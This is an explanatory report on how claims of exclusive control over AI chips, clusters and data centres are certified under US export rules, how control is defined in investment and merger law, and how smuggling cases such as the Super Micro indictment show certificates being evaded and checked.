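# Certified exclusive control over AI chips, staff and facilities: how it is circumvented, detected and judged in law

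## What a certificate of control over AI computing says

A certificate of control over AI computing is a signed statement, addressed to an authority or a business partner, about who controls particular AI chips, computing capacity, staff or facilities, and usually about who has no access to them. No known export rule provides for a document with that title, so a reader has to piece the claim together from export licence applications, end-user statements, undertakings by data-centre operators and declarations under international agreements on AI. The last of these are so far only an idea.

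Most of these documents exist because the United States restricts who may obtain the most powerful AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that administers export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, imposed the first broad controls on such chips in October 2022 and widened them a year later. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Customs officers can stop a shipment but can't tell who will be using the chips two years later, perhaps over a network from another country, so BIS has the parties state this in writing.

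### From the chip to the person who uses it

An AI chip is a processor that does very many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. BIS measures its power as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. A fast chip is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so some BIS rules also count memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory.

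Manufacturers mount several chips in a server. Operators wire servers together into a cluster, which can work on a single job, and house clusters in a data centre with the power and cooling they need. The owner of the hardware may not be the user, because customers can rent computing power over a network. The trade calls this Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS) or, more loosely, cloud rental. Remote access means using a chip this way without possessing it.

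Many parties can stand between the designer of a chip and the person whose program runs on it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chips are sold. Some end customers buy directly from a chip designer such as Nvidia, others from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others through distributors. The few large distributors (mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) rarely sell to end customers. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world. After delivery, an operator runs the data centre and may let part of it to a tenant, and the tenant may have customers of its own.

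Under the present regime, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, neither Nvidia nor a server builder is responsible for what happens after a resale unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips, that is, to move them to a person or place that the authorisation does not cover. A red flag (a suspicious fact about the transaction) obliges the seller to inquire, so it cannot protect itself by ignoring one. Foreign resellers are also liable under the EAR, but tracking chips through a foreign company's records may be impractical without help from that company's government. In practice, much of what a seller knows about later buyers therefore comes from statements signed by parties further down the chain.

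### The parts of the claim

To understand a certificate of control over AI computing, a reader needs to know who signs it, which resource it covers, who controls that resource according to the signer, who has to stay out, for how long, and what follows if the statement is false.

The meaning of a certificate of control depends on the resource it covers, which a quick reading can miss. "Our company controls the cluster" is a statement about ownership if the resource is a set of servers, but about customers if the resource is computing time. The signer also matters, because an exporter's signature does not carry the same weight as one from the operator who hands out the passwords.

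### The BIS rule of January 2026

On 15 January 2026, BIS published a new licensing policy in the Federal Register (2026) for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS had previously reviewed applications to export these chips to China or Macau under a presumption of denial, meaning that it refused them by default. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

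The milder review covers only exports from the United States to end users located in China or Macau. Re-exports to China from a third country stay under the presumption of denial, as do sales to a company headquartered in China for use elsewhere, such as in a Malaysian data centre. To qualify for the milder review, the applicant must also submit a certification under nine headings, or at least commit to submitting it before export. Otherwise the application falls back under the presumption of denial.

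The table lists the nine headings. The "ultimate consignee" is the party that finally receives the chips, and the "ultimate parent" is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a seller verifies a customer's identity, ownership and intended use. Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. The last column is inferred from the nature of each fact.

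| Heading | What the applicant states or supplies | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Product and past sales | Units shipped to US commercial customers for use in the United States; the chip's performance figures; reasons for any change in them since launch | Applicant |
| US supply | Data showing that the exports will delay no US order for the applicant's advanced chips and divert no foundry capacity from US users | Applicant and its chip manufacturer |
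| Volume cap | Evidence that exports to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to US users up to the application | Applicant |
| Excluded uses and users | Confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes, that no party under specified US restrictions takes part, and that neither such parties nor military users will get remote access | Consignee |
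| Customer checks | A description of the consignee's KYC procedures against remote access by those users | Consignee |
| Remote users | A list of intended IaaS users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela | Consignee |
| Cloud services | Verification that a consignee or user offering IaaS will keep excluded parties out, will pass on no model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed end user or without BIS authorisation, and will give excluded parties no access, even indirect, to algorithms trained on them | Consignee and its tenants |
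| Physical security | A description of security at the consignee's site | Consignee |
| Testing | Confirmation that an independent US laboratory will review every shipment before export | Applicant and laboratory |

Three of the nine headings protect American buyers and have nothing to do with control. If US users have received 400,000 units of a chip, the cap allows 200,000 for China and Macau, regardless of who runs them. The headings address who uses the chips only from the fourth onward, and there the signer is mostly vouching for somebody else, because five headings concern conduct at a site that the applicant does not run. BIS plainly foresaw this. The applicant has to get the list of remote users from the consignee, or from another party that knows, and may verify the cloud terms "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary". The certificate BIS receives therefore rests partly on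 a foreign customer's account of its own customers.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS lists, among the things to certify, that the consignee "will employ rigorous" KYC procedures. The operative paragraph requires only that the applicant obtain and submit a description of the procedures, which can be accurate even if staff at the data centre ignore them every day. This weakness is real but limited, because the applicant separately confirms that no excluded party will get remote access. If one does, that confirmation is wrong, however good the procedures looked on paper.

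The list of remote users is a disclosure, and being on it does not by itself bar a user from the chips. For example, a commercial firm in Shanghai can appear on the list and use the chips lawfully if BIS grants the licence. A tenant with no tie to the eight named places need not be listed. The list also covers "intended" users, but the paragraph sets no timetable for updating it when the data centre signs up new ones.

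The January certificate covers the six questions unevenly. The licence applicant signs it. The resource is a stated chip model, but the promises also cover what users train on it. The certificate names no controller; the rule assumes that the consignee decides how the chips are used. It does specify the excluded parties in detail, so it is much closer to a certificate of exclusion than to one of full exclusive control, in which one party decides how a resource is used and no excluded party can use it or direct its use. The sales figures are a snapshot, while the promises about access and model weights have no end date.

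The rule sets out no penalty for a false certificate; the sanctions are elsewhere in the law. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by whatever methods it thinks fit, but it gives no schedule. The only outside check built into the certification is the laboratory review, which measures what the chips can do, so no independent party has to confirm who uses them.

### Other places where the claim occurs

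The simplest version is the end-user statement, which records who will use the goods and for what. It accompanies the invoice, purchase order and shipping papers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters, auditors or BIS check that the parties and quantities in all these documents match the licence. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and companies can conceal information behind obscure corporate structures. They think it would catch actors of low to moderate sophistication.

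In October 2024, BIS introduced a more demanding model, the Data Center Validated End User programme, through the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An approved data centre outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The operator's application had to include a list of current and potential customers (unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented this), its business links with parties on US restriction lists, its rules on staff access, and a plan showing how much computing power each end use required. Its national government also had to give assurances to the US government. BIS could attach further conditions, including a ban on access for people working for entities or countries of concern and a limit on the computing power supplied to them.

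This differs from the January 2026 certificate in two ways. The operator itself, which could see who the users were, certified the end use and its own compliance to the exporter before the first shipment. It then had to report to BIS every six months on its chip inventory, its use of computing power and its customers. It also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. These requirements did not guarantee that its statements were true, but an operator that wanted to hide a customer would have had to leave that customer out of every report and conceal them during any on-site review.

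The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review some export licences for AI chips. The bill, from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would require licences for certain chips bound for "countries of concern", including China and Russia, with advance notice to Congress as with major arms sales, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Critics on the right objected that it takes control of chip exports away from the president. The committee advanced it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. As introduced, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution in that time, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). The bill had not become law by late November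 2026. Members of both parties hoped to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, but the version the House had passed contained none comparable to those proposed in the Senate.

Declarations under an AI treaty are the most speculative case. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the methods they describe for export controls could later help monitor international AI agreements, which would need credible verification to work. A government declaring its clusters under such an agreement would make much the same claim as an exporter does now, except that the signer would be a state.

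### False certificates, hollow ones, and lawful arrangements

People who complain that a certificate of control "was circumvented" may mean any of three different things. Suppose an operator in Shenzhen receives H200-class chips under the January rule.

The certificate is false if the application states that no military user will have remote access, but the operator has already promised a military research institute time on the cluster. Proving this requires evidence such as logs, contracts or witnesses. The exporter that signed the certificate may not be to blame, since it may have believed what the operator told it.

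Suppose the operator rents the cluster to a company in Singapore with no parent in any of the eight named places, and this company runs only jobs ordered by a commercial firm in Beijing. The Singapore company need not appear on the list of remote users. Whether the Beijing firm must appear depends on whether "remote end user" includes someone who orders the work but never logs in, which is unclear from the paragraph. If the term is read narrowly to exclude such a firm, every line of the certificate is true, but BIS still does not learn who in those places would be using the chips, which was the purpose of the list. Better evidence would not help, because nobody has lied. The problem is how the rule defines its terms, or whether a court would look past the form of the deal to its substance.

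The third case is an arrangement that the rule does not cover, and for years the main example was cloud rental. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR. BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. So by the mid-2020s a company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could, it appeared, rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of AI chips. An operator in Malaysia could truthfully certify that the chips would stay in its own building and then rent them to a Chinese customer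 without breaking the rules, as most people read them.

The boundary of this third case can change. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop remote computing through third countries from being used to get round the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November to supply chips to a data centre that gives such companies more than 12 million TPP in total.

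BIS also maintains that part of the older trade was already unlawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS reads an existing licence requirement as applying where a company from the restricted countries buys the chips or takes more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and they fit poorly with the 2009 advice. If BIS is right, an operator who signed a statement in 2024 that its use of the chips complied with the EAR may have signed something that BIS now considers wrong, even though nothing in its data centre has changed since.

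## Control, exclusivity and sharing

An operator can describe its data centre accurately and still sign a wrong statement, because the authority that reads it may mean something different by "control". Control can mean owning the chips, housing them, using them or bearing the financial loss if they are stolen. Different companies often fill these roles, so the meanings need to be separated before anyone can say who has exclusive control of a cluster.

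### Five powers over a chip

Control over a chip consists of five powers. Legal title is ownership, including the right to sell the chip or pledge it to a bank. Physical possession means keeping the chip in one's own locked building. The right to use is permission to run programs on the chip, usually granted by contract. Technical command is the practical ability to decide what the chip does. Whoever holds the administrator credentials can open accounts and schedule, prioritize or stop any job. Economic benefit means gaining from the work and bearing the loss if it fails or the chip stands idle.

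A single cloud deal can divide the powers over a computing cluster among several companies. A leasing company may own the servers, a data-centre firm may house them and a cloud provider may administer them. A start-up may rent them to train a model for a drug company, which pays for the work and keeps the result. Any of these companies could claim, with some justification, to control the cluster.

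The right to use chips is easily confused with technical command, which is the ability to run work on them. A tenant whose provider has locked its account still has the right to use the chips but can't run anything. An administrator can run whatever he likes even though no contract permits it, so a lawyer who reads only the contracts will miss his technical command.

For a certificate of control, the right to use and technical command matter most, since they determine whose programs run. Title, possession and economic benefit are mainly evidence of who has these. An owner can usually insist on getting the passwords, and a company that pays part of a cluster's running costs probably gets something in return. But a leasing company that holds only title doesn't decide what its servers compute.

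### Developer A and developer B

Suppose developer A owns 10,000 AI chips and keeps them in its own data centre. A certifies to an authority that it has exclusive control over them and that no other AI developer uses them. A gives developer B 30% of the chips' hours in a side agreement that the authority never sees. B logs in through accounts that A's staff opened, pays 30% of the running costs and keeps the models it trains.

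| Power | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | All 10,000 chips | None |
| Physical possession | All 10,000 chips | None |
| Right to use | 70% of the hours | 30% of the hours, under the side agreement |
| Technical command | Administrator credentials for the whole cluster | Can start and stop its own jobs during its hours |
| Economic benefit | The results of its own work; bears 70% of the running costs | The models it trains; bears 30% of the running costs |

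Suppose AI developer A certifies that it has exclusive control over a site's chips, but has an agreement that lets developer B use them. The certificate is false because another AI developer uses the chips. An inspector who visits the site will still find A's name on the invoices, A's guards at the door and A's administrators running the systems. A can also cut B off at any moment, if it is willing to break the agreement.

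A year has 8,760 hours, so the cluster supplies 87.6 million chip-hours, of which B gets about 26.3 million. What A can certify depends on how it delivers those hours. If B gets 3,000 particular chips around the clock and its accounts reach no others, A still has exclusive control over the remaining 7,000 and could truthfully certify that number. If B instead gets all 10,000 chips for 7.2 hours a day, A has no chip to itself for the whole day. B's share of the computing is the same, but B can now run jobs that need more than 3,000 chips at once. A certificate that covers only part of a cluster's capacity should therefore state which chips it covers and during which hours.

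### Exclusive against whom

Taken literally, nobody has exclusive control over a large cluster. Maintenance contractors log in, and the cloud provider can pull the plug. Exclusivity only becomes a claim that somebody could check once the certificate names the parties it is meant to keep out. A party has exclusive control over a resource, against a given class of excluded parties and for a given period, if two conditions hold:

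1. The party decides what runs on the resource.
2. At no time in the period can any member of the excluded class run a job on the resource, or determine which job somebody else runs on it.

The second condition concerns what excluded parties *can* do, whereas sharing in practice concerns what they actually do. If A gives B a working password that B never uses, there is no sharing in practice and the usage logs will show none, but A does not have exclusive control against B. An auditor who checks only the logs will therefore miss some false certificates.

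The class can be a list of names or a description. Checking an account list for "developer B" takes little effort, but B can easily come back under another name. A description such as "any company with headquarters in China" also covers companies that do not exist yet, but it requires the signer to investigate every customer.

### How existing law defines control

Lawmakers have long defined control, though mostly of companies. For reviews of foreign investments in US businesses by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting a business, "whether or not exercised". This power can come from shares, board seats, contracts, informal arrangements or other means. Important matters include leasing out the main assets, relocating facilities, approving the operating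 budget, ending significant contracts, and appointing or dismissing employees with access to sensitive technology.

The worked examples in the rule show that a foreign investor can control a business while owning little of it. A foreign fund with 7% of the voting shares has control if it can also terminate the business's significant contracts. A foreign company with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as the power to block a sale of all the assets. In another pair of examples, five unrelated foreign investors hold 10% of the votes each. They control the business if they have an informal arrangement to act in concert, but not otherwise, although the shareholder register is the same either way.

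Several parties can control the same company at once. In one CFIUS example, a general partner runs an investment fund with two limited partners, who can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on the boards of other companies, and all three have control. A signer who proves that it controls a company therefore hasn't proved that no one else does.

In the European Union, *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004) defines control as the "possibility of exercising decisive influence" on a company. Owning the company's assets or having a right to use them can confer control. A party also has control if it has the power to exercise the relevant rights without holding them. Guidance from the European Commission (2021), first published in 2008, adds that a party can have control without having exercised its influence, but the possibility of exercising it must be effective.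 Where one company buys shares as a mere vehicle for another, the Commission attributes control to the company behind the purchase, and it may look at the source of the money or at family links to identify that company.

The EU test would fit chips badly because it concerns lasting changes in the structure of a market. A contract confers control only if it runs for a very long time, whereas a developer can train a model in months. In one hotel case, the Commission considered 10 to 15 years long enough but three years too short. The assets must also form a business with its own turnover, so a research cluster without outside customers would probably not qualify.

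UK law sets a lower threshold. Under section 26 of the Enterprise Act 2002 (*Part 3 Mergers*), the authorities may treat someone as controlling a company if they are able "materially to influence" its policy. If that person later moves from influencing the policy to controlling it, the change can count as a new merger.

Of these legal tests, the one in the US arms export rules is the closest to technical command. Under it, foreign control means that foreign persons can direct a firm's "general policies or day-to-day operations" (as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.65*). Running a cluster is a day-to-day operation, and a board of directors may know very little about it.

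The European Commission cautions that "control" may have a different meaning in tax, aviation or media law. If a certificate doesn't define the word, the signer can choose whichever meaning suits them.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under British merger law. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) distinguishes a controlling interest, de facto control and material influence. A party with de facto control can determine a company's policy, meaning its strategy and behaviour in the market, while a party with material influence can only affect that policy. The CMA found no "bright line" between the two and considered how the partnership worked in practice as well as its formal terms.

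Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and was its largest investor, but had no right to appoint a director. It was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power until January 2025, when the companies agreed to give Microsoft a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, though it remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models.

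The CMA had begun to look into the partnership in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company announced his return four days later. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, which raised the question of whether it could overrule the board. The CMA decided that Microsoft had been influential but had not driven events. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition for Altman's return.

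The CMA considered that Microsoft's supply of computing power still gave it a high degree of influence over OpenAI after the January changes. But OpenAI had also found new investors, secured other sources of computing power and pursued deals with third parties, in ways that did not serve Microsoft's interests. In March 2025, the CMA therefore concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not control. That finding applies to the partnership as it stood then.

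OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had been able to exert material influence since 2019, and OpenAI gave examples of the means of influence Microsoft had used. If OpenAI had certified in December 2023 that no outsider had material influence over it, the certificate would have been wrong by the CMA's standard, though OpenAI might not have intended to deceive anyone. The CMA based its view partly on internal documents, which the recipient of a certificate does not normally get.

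The CMA's finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's policy also does not show who could have run a job on the machines, which is what a certificate of control over chips would need to establish. Microsoft supplied the computing power through its own cloud, while OpenAI decided which models to develop. In terms of the five powers, Microsoft had possession and presumably much of the technical command, and OpenAI had the right to use. An authority that copied the merger test into a certificate would learn about boards and strategy rather than about who uses the chips.

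### Hard cases

Suppose a developer reserves 4,000 chips from a cloud provider for three years. The developer decides what runs by scheduling the jobs, but the provider keeps possession of the chips and the deepest technical control over them, so it could run its own jobs or lend out idle hours. The developer does not have exclusive control if the provider belongs to the excluded class. Otherwise the claim can hold, but the developer probably can't see from its own account whether anyone else gets the idle hours, so a reliable certificate would need the provider's signature too. EU merger guidance supports, up to a point, treating such a provider as acting on its customer's behalf. The European Commission sees no change of control in simple outsourcing, even if an IT contractor directs the customer's equipment and staff, as long as that equipment and staff serve only that customer.

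A lender with the right to take over a data centre if the borrower defaults has no password and runs no jobs while the loan is in good order. The CFIUS definition of control covers power "whether or not exercised", but the better reading is that this lender does not yet have the power, because it depends on a default that has not happened. One could still argue that the phrase makes the lender a controller from the start. The CMA treats a loan as a possible source of influence if the lender gets rights beyond those it needs to protect its investment. A right to approve tenants from the first day seems to go beyond that protection, unlike a right to seize the site after a default.

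If the lender belongs to the excluded class, a certificate that was true at signing becomes false when the lender takes over, even though nobody lied. A sensible rule would require disclosure of the lender's right to take over, and a new certificate after a takeover. EU merger law exempts insolvency administrators and, on conditions, banks that hold shares for resale within a year. An authority worried about AI chips could not copy the exemption for banks, because a year is long enough to train a model.

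In a joint venture where two parents own the company that runs the cluster and each can veto strategic decisions, neither parent has exclusive control. The venture can certify itself as the sole decision-maker, but the authority must then check whether either parent belongs to the excluded class. If an excluded parent can have the venture run its jobs, the claim fails. It is less clear whether the claim fails if that parent can only block jobs, because it doesn't choose any job directly but could get much the same result by blocking everything except the work it wants.

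A parent company that approves its subsidiary's operating budget holds one of the powers on the CFIUS list, so it may well control the subsidiary. Whether it also controls the chips depends partly on how detailed the budget is. A cap on total spending limits how much computing the subsidiary does but not what it computes, while a budget with a separate line for each project gives the parent much more control over how the chips are used. A sole owner hardly needs the budget, because it can replace the managers. The European Commission cites a court finding that companies comply "in any event" with the decisions of the shareholders who control them. A signer should therefore assume that a parent that is the sole owner can direct the use of the chips even if it has never logged in, and that a claim of exclusive control that leaves out this parent fails.

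If one customer buys 95% of an operator's hours, merger lawyers would ask whether the operator has become so dependent that the customer controls it. Under the EU guidance, that happens only in exceptional cases, where a very important long-term contract is combined with structural links between the companies. Selling any share of the hours to a customer in the excluded class, even 1%, makes the exclusivity claim false. A large share also matters to whom the certificate should name as controller. If an operator names itself but its only big customer schedules nearly every job, the certificate may name the wrong party.

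### Can anyone certify exclusivity in a shared cloud?

A sceptic could argue that exclusive control over cloud hardware is impossible to certify, because clouds exist in order to share it. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Exclusive control means that nobody except the controller can use the hardware or direct its use.
2. AI developers often rent their computing power from cloud providers.
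3. A provider keeps possession and technical command of the hardware it rents out, and it earns its money by serving many customers from a common pool.
4. So at least two parties hold some of the five powers over any rented chip, and another tenant may get the chip as soon as the present one leaves.
5. Therefore nobody can truthfully certify exclusive control over rented chips.

The second premise has good support. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent computing power because data centres are expensive to build and large ones cost less to run per unit of computing. It also notes that some leading AI firms manage their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with large cloud companies, so the argument does not apply to every cluster. The third and fourth premises are a fair description of ordinary cloud rental, although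 tenants change less often when reservations are long.

The first premise is the weak one because it requires excluding everyone else. A certificate only needs to show that named parties were kept away from named uses. Similarly, a hotel can truthfully state that a banned guest did not stay there last year, even though thousands of other people did. The BIS rule of January 2026 works this way.

This reply defeats the argument as stated, but a provider still has to recognise excluded customers and banned uses. It knows the name on the account and the bill, but the named customer may be acting for an excluded party. According to Heim and colleagues, billing information and basic technical data probably allow providers to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power the job uses. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers can't verify finer details,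 such as what kind of data the customer trained on. An authority may therefore be able to check a ban on training runs above a certain size. A ban on military use is much harder to check, because a military training job can look just like a commercial one from outside.

Sharing is harder to detect when the provider and the AI developer are the same company or work closely together. Heim and colleagues warn that an AI company should not be able to escape oversight by labelling usage as internal. Developer A could do this by having its own employees run B's jobs instead of opening accounts for B. B would have no password and appear in no log, but it would still determine what runs on the chips for 30% of the hours, so A's certificate would still be false. An investigator would have to look for evidence outside the cluster's accounts, such as B's payments to A, messages between their staff,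 or a model that B could not have trained on its own hardware.

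## Whether the certified chips are where the certificate says

The simplest claim in a certificate of control is that the chips with the listed serial numbers are in a particular building. If the chips have been moved to another country, whoever holds them there will normally decide what they compute, and the certificate's other promises lose most of their value. An authority can send someone to check that the chips are there, but inspectors can be deceived. US prosecutors allege that the Commerce Department inspected a warehouse in December 2025 and that the people there had prepared imitation servers for the visit.

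### The Super Micro case

The allegation comes from an indictment that federal prosecutors in New York unsealed on 19 March 2026 against three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

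According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the company as OBON, of Bangkok. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to the company through Taiwan. Prosecutors allege that the company then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China without a licence. At least $510 million worth was allegedly sent to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

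Super Micro's compliance staff had papers naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user. As the buyer's orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

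In August 2025, the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas, that the real servers had already gone to China, and that some of the same replicas were used again for the Commerce Department's inspection in December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then attached elsewhere. Sun allegedly answered questions during the inspection while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department calls the staging an "attempt" to pass the inspection, which does not establish whether the officials believed what they saw.

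The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. In December 2026 he was under home detention in New York, with sentencing due on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. EconoTimes gives 3 May 2027 as his next court date and reports that Chang is still at large in Taiwan. The account above remains an allegation against Liaw and Chang.

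The Justice Department's announcement leaves out how the investigation began. The evidence it describes, camera footage and encrypted messages, would not have been in the buyer's file at Super Micro. In the messages, the participants allegedly discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to keep the compliance team from finding out.

### Three other prosecutions

Alan Hao Hsu was the first person convicted in an AI chip diversion case, according to the US Attorney in Houston. He pleaded guilty in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Prosecutors accused Hsu and his company, Hao Global, of buying Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and lying on the shipping documents to send them to China and Hong Kong. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the documents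 described such cargo as adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers. Prosecutors called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. Companies and people with ties to China, including a logistics firm in Hong Kong, had wired Hsu more than $50 million.

The court unsealed records of Hsu's case in December 2025, after his plea, and set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Federal agents also arrested two people in New York and Virginia whom prosecutors accuse of mislabelling chips bound for China. EconoTimes reports an allegation in the Houston case that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that doesn't exist.

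In Tampa, Florida, the Department of Justice charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China illegally. Two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Jing Chen, appeared in court on 19 November 2025, according to MCAC's copy of the announcement, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that the buyer was a company called Janford Realtor, which they say had never completed a real-estate deal. EconoTimes reviewed five federal cases in December 2026 and reported guilty pleas and judgments among them, but it did not attribute any to this case, so the accusations are best treated as unproven.

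The newest case is against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on a three-count indictment over more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he sent the servers to Malaysia and Singapore and had them shipped on to China. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail. The case was at the indictment stage in October, and Lui is presumed innocent.

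One order in the indictment shows how little an inspector can learn from the first leg of a shipment. In January 2024, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.614 million, and they travelled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. According to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*, prosecutors cite a later email to a Malaysian government official that allegedly confirmed all 27 had gone on to a buyer in China. They also cite $176 million that Earthmade allegedly received from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. Such sums would more naturally come from an ordinary server customer than from a shipping company.

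An inspector abroad could have done nothing about Hsu's chips, because the cargo was falsely described and no foreign data centre was supposed to hold them. In the Lui case, the paperwork appeared valid when the servers left, since the United States did not then require a licence for Malaysia or Singapore. Somebody would have had to follow the servers to Kuala Lumpur and ask to see them again later. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. An exporter who names a false end user in one of those countries will now mislead a licensing authority as well as a manufacturer.

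Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. If that figure is right, more than half were diverted, which affects how thorough an inspection needs to be. Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

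### How experts rate the checks

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking where chips are. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published their paper in August 2026, and they reissued it in September.

| Check | What the checker does | Effectiveness, in the authors' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Follows a sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low |
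| On-site inspection | Visits the building and compares the chips with the inventory | High |
| Fixed cameras | Watches the site over secure video from installed cameras | Medium |
| Directed video walkthrough | Tells staff with a camera where to go and what to open | Medium |
| Random return request | Has the owner send in particular chips at short notice | High |
| Signal delay | Times a chip's reply to a server at a known place | High |

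A check rated "high" would be difficult to evade for state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind intermediaries and brokers set up to resell chips. A "medium" check has gaps that a sophisticated actor could use, and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" check alone. The ratings are the authors' judgement and do not come from tests, so "high" does not correspond to a measured detection rate, and two checks with the same rating may differ a good deal in practice.

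### Documents and electricity

An auditor can trace a randomly chosen chip on paper by following its records from the manufacturer to the building where it is supposed to be. The auditor compares the exporter's licence with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (which describes the cargo and names the parties) and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Carriers and warehouses keep some of these records for their own purposes, so forging a consistent set may require help from several companies.

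The records can still trace chips only as far as the last honest entry. If workers ship servers out in unmarked boxes and no one records the departure, the warehouse receipt correctly shows that the servers arrived but not that they have left. Avellar and Grunewald limit the method to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries because resales abroad are hard to trace.

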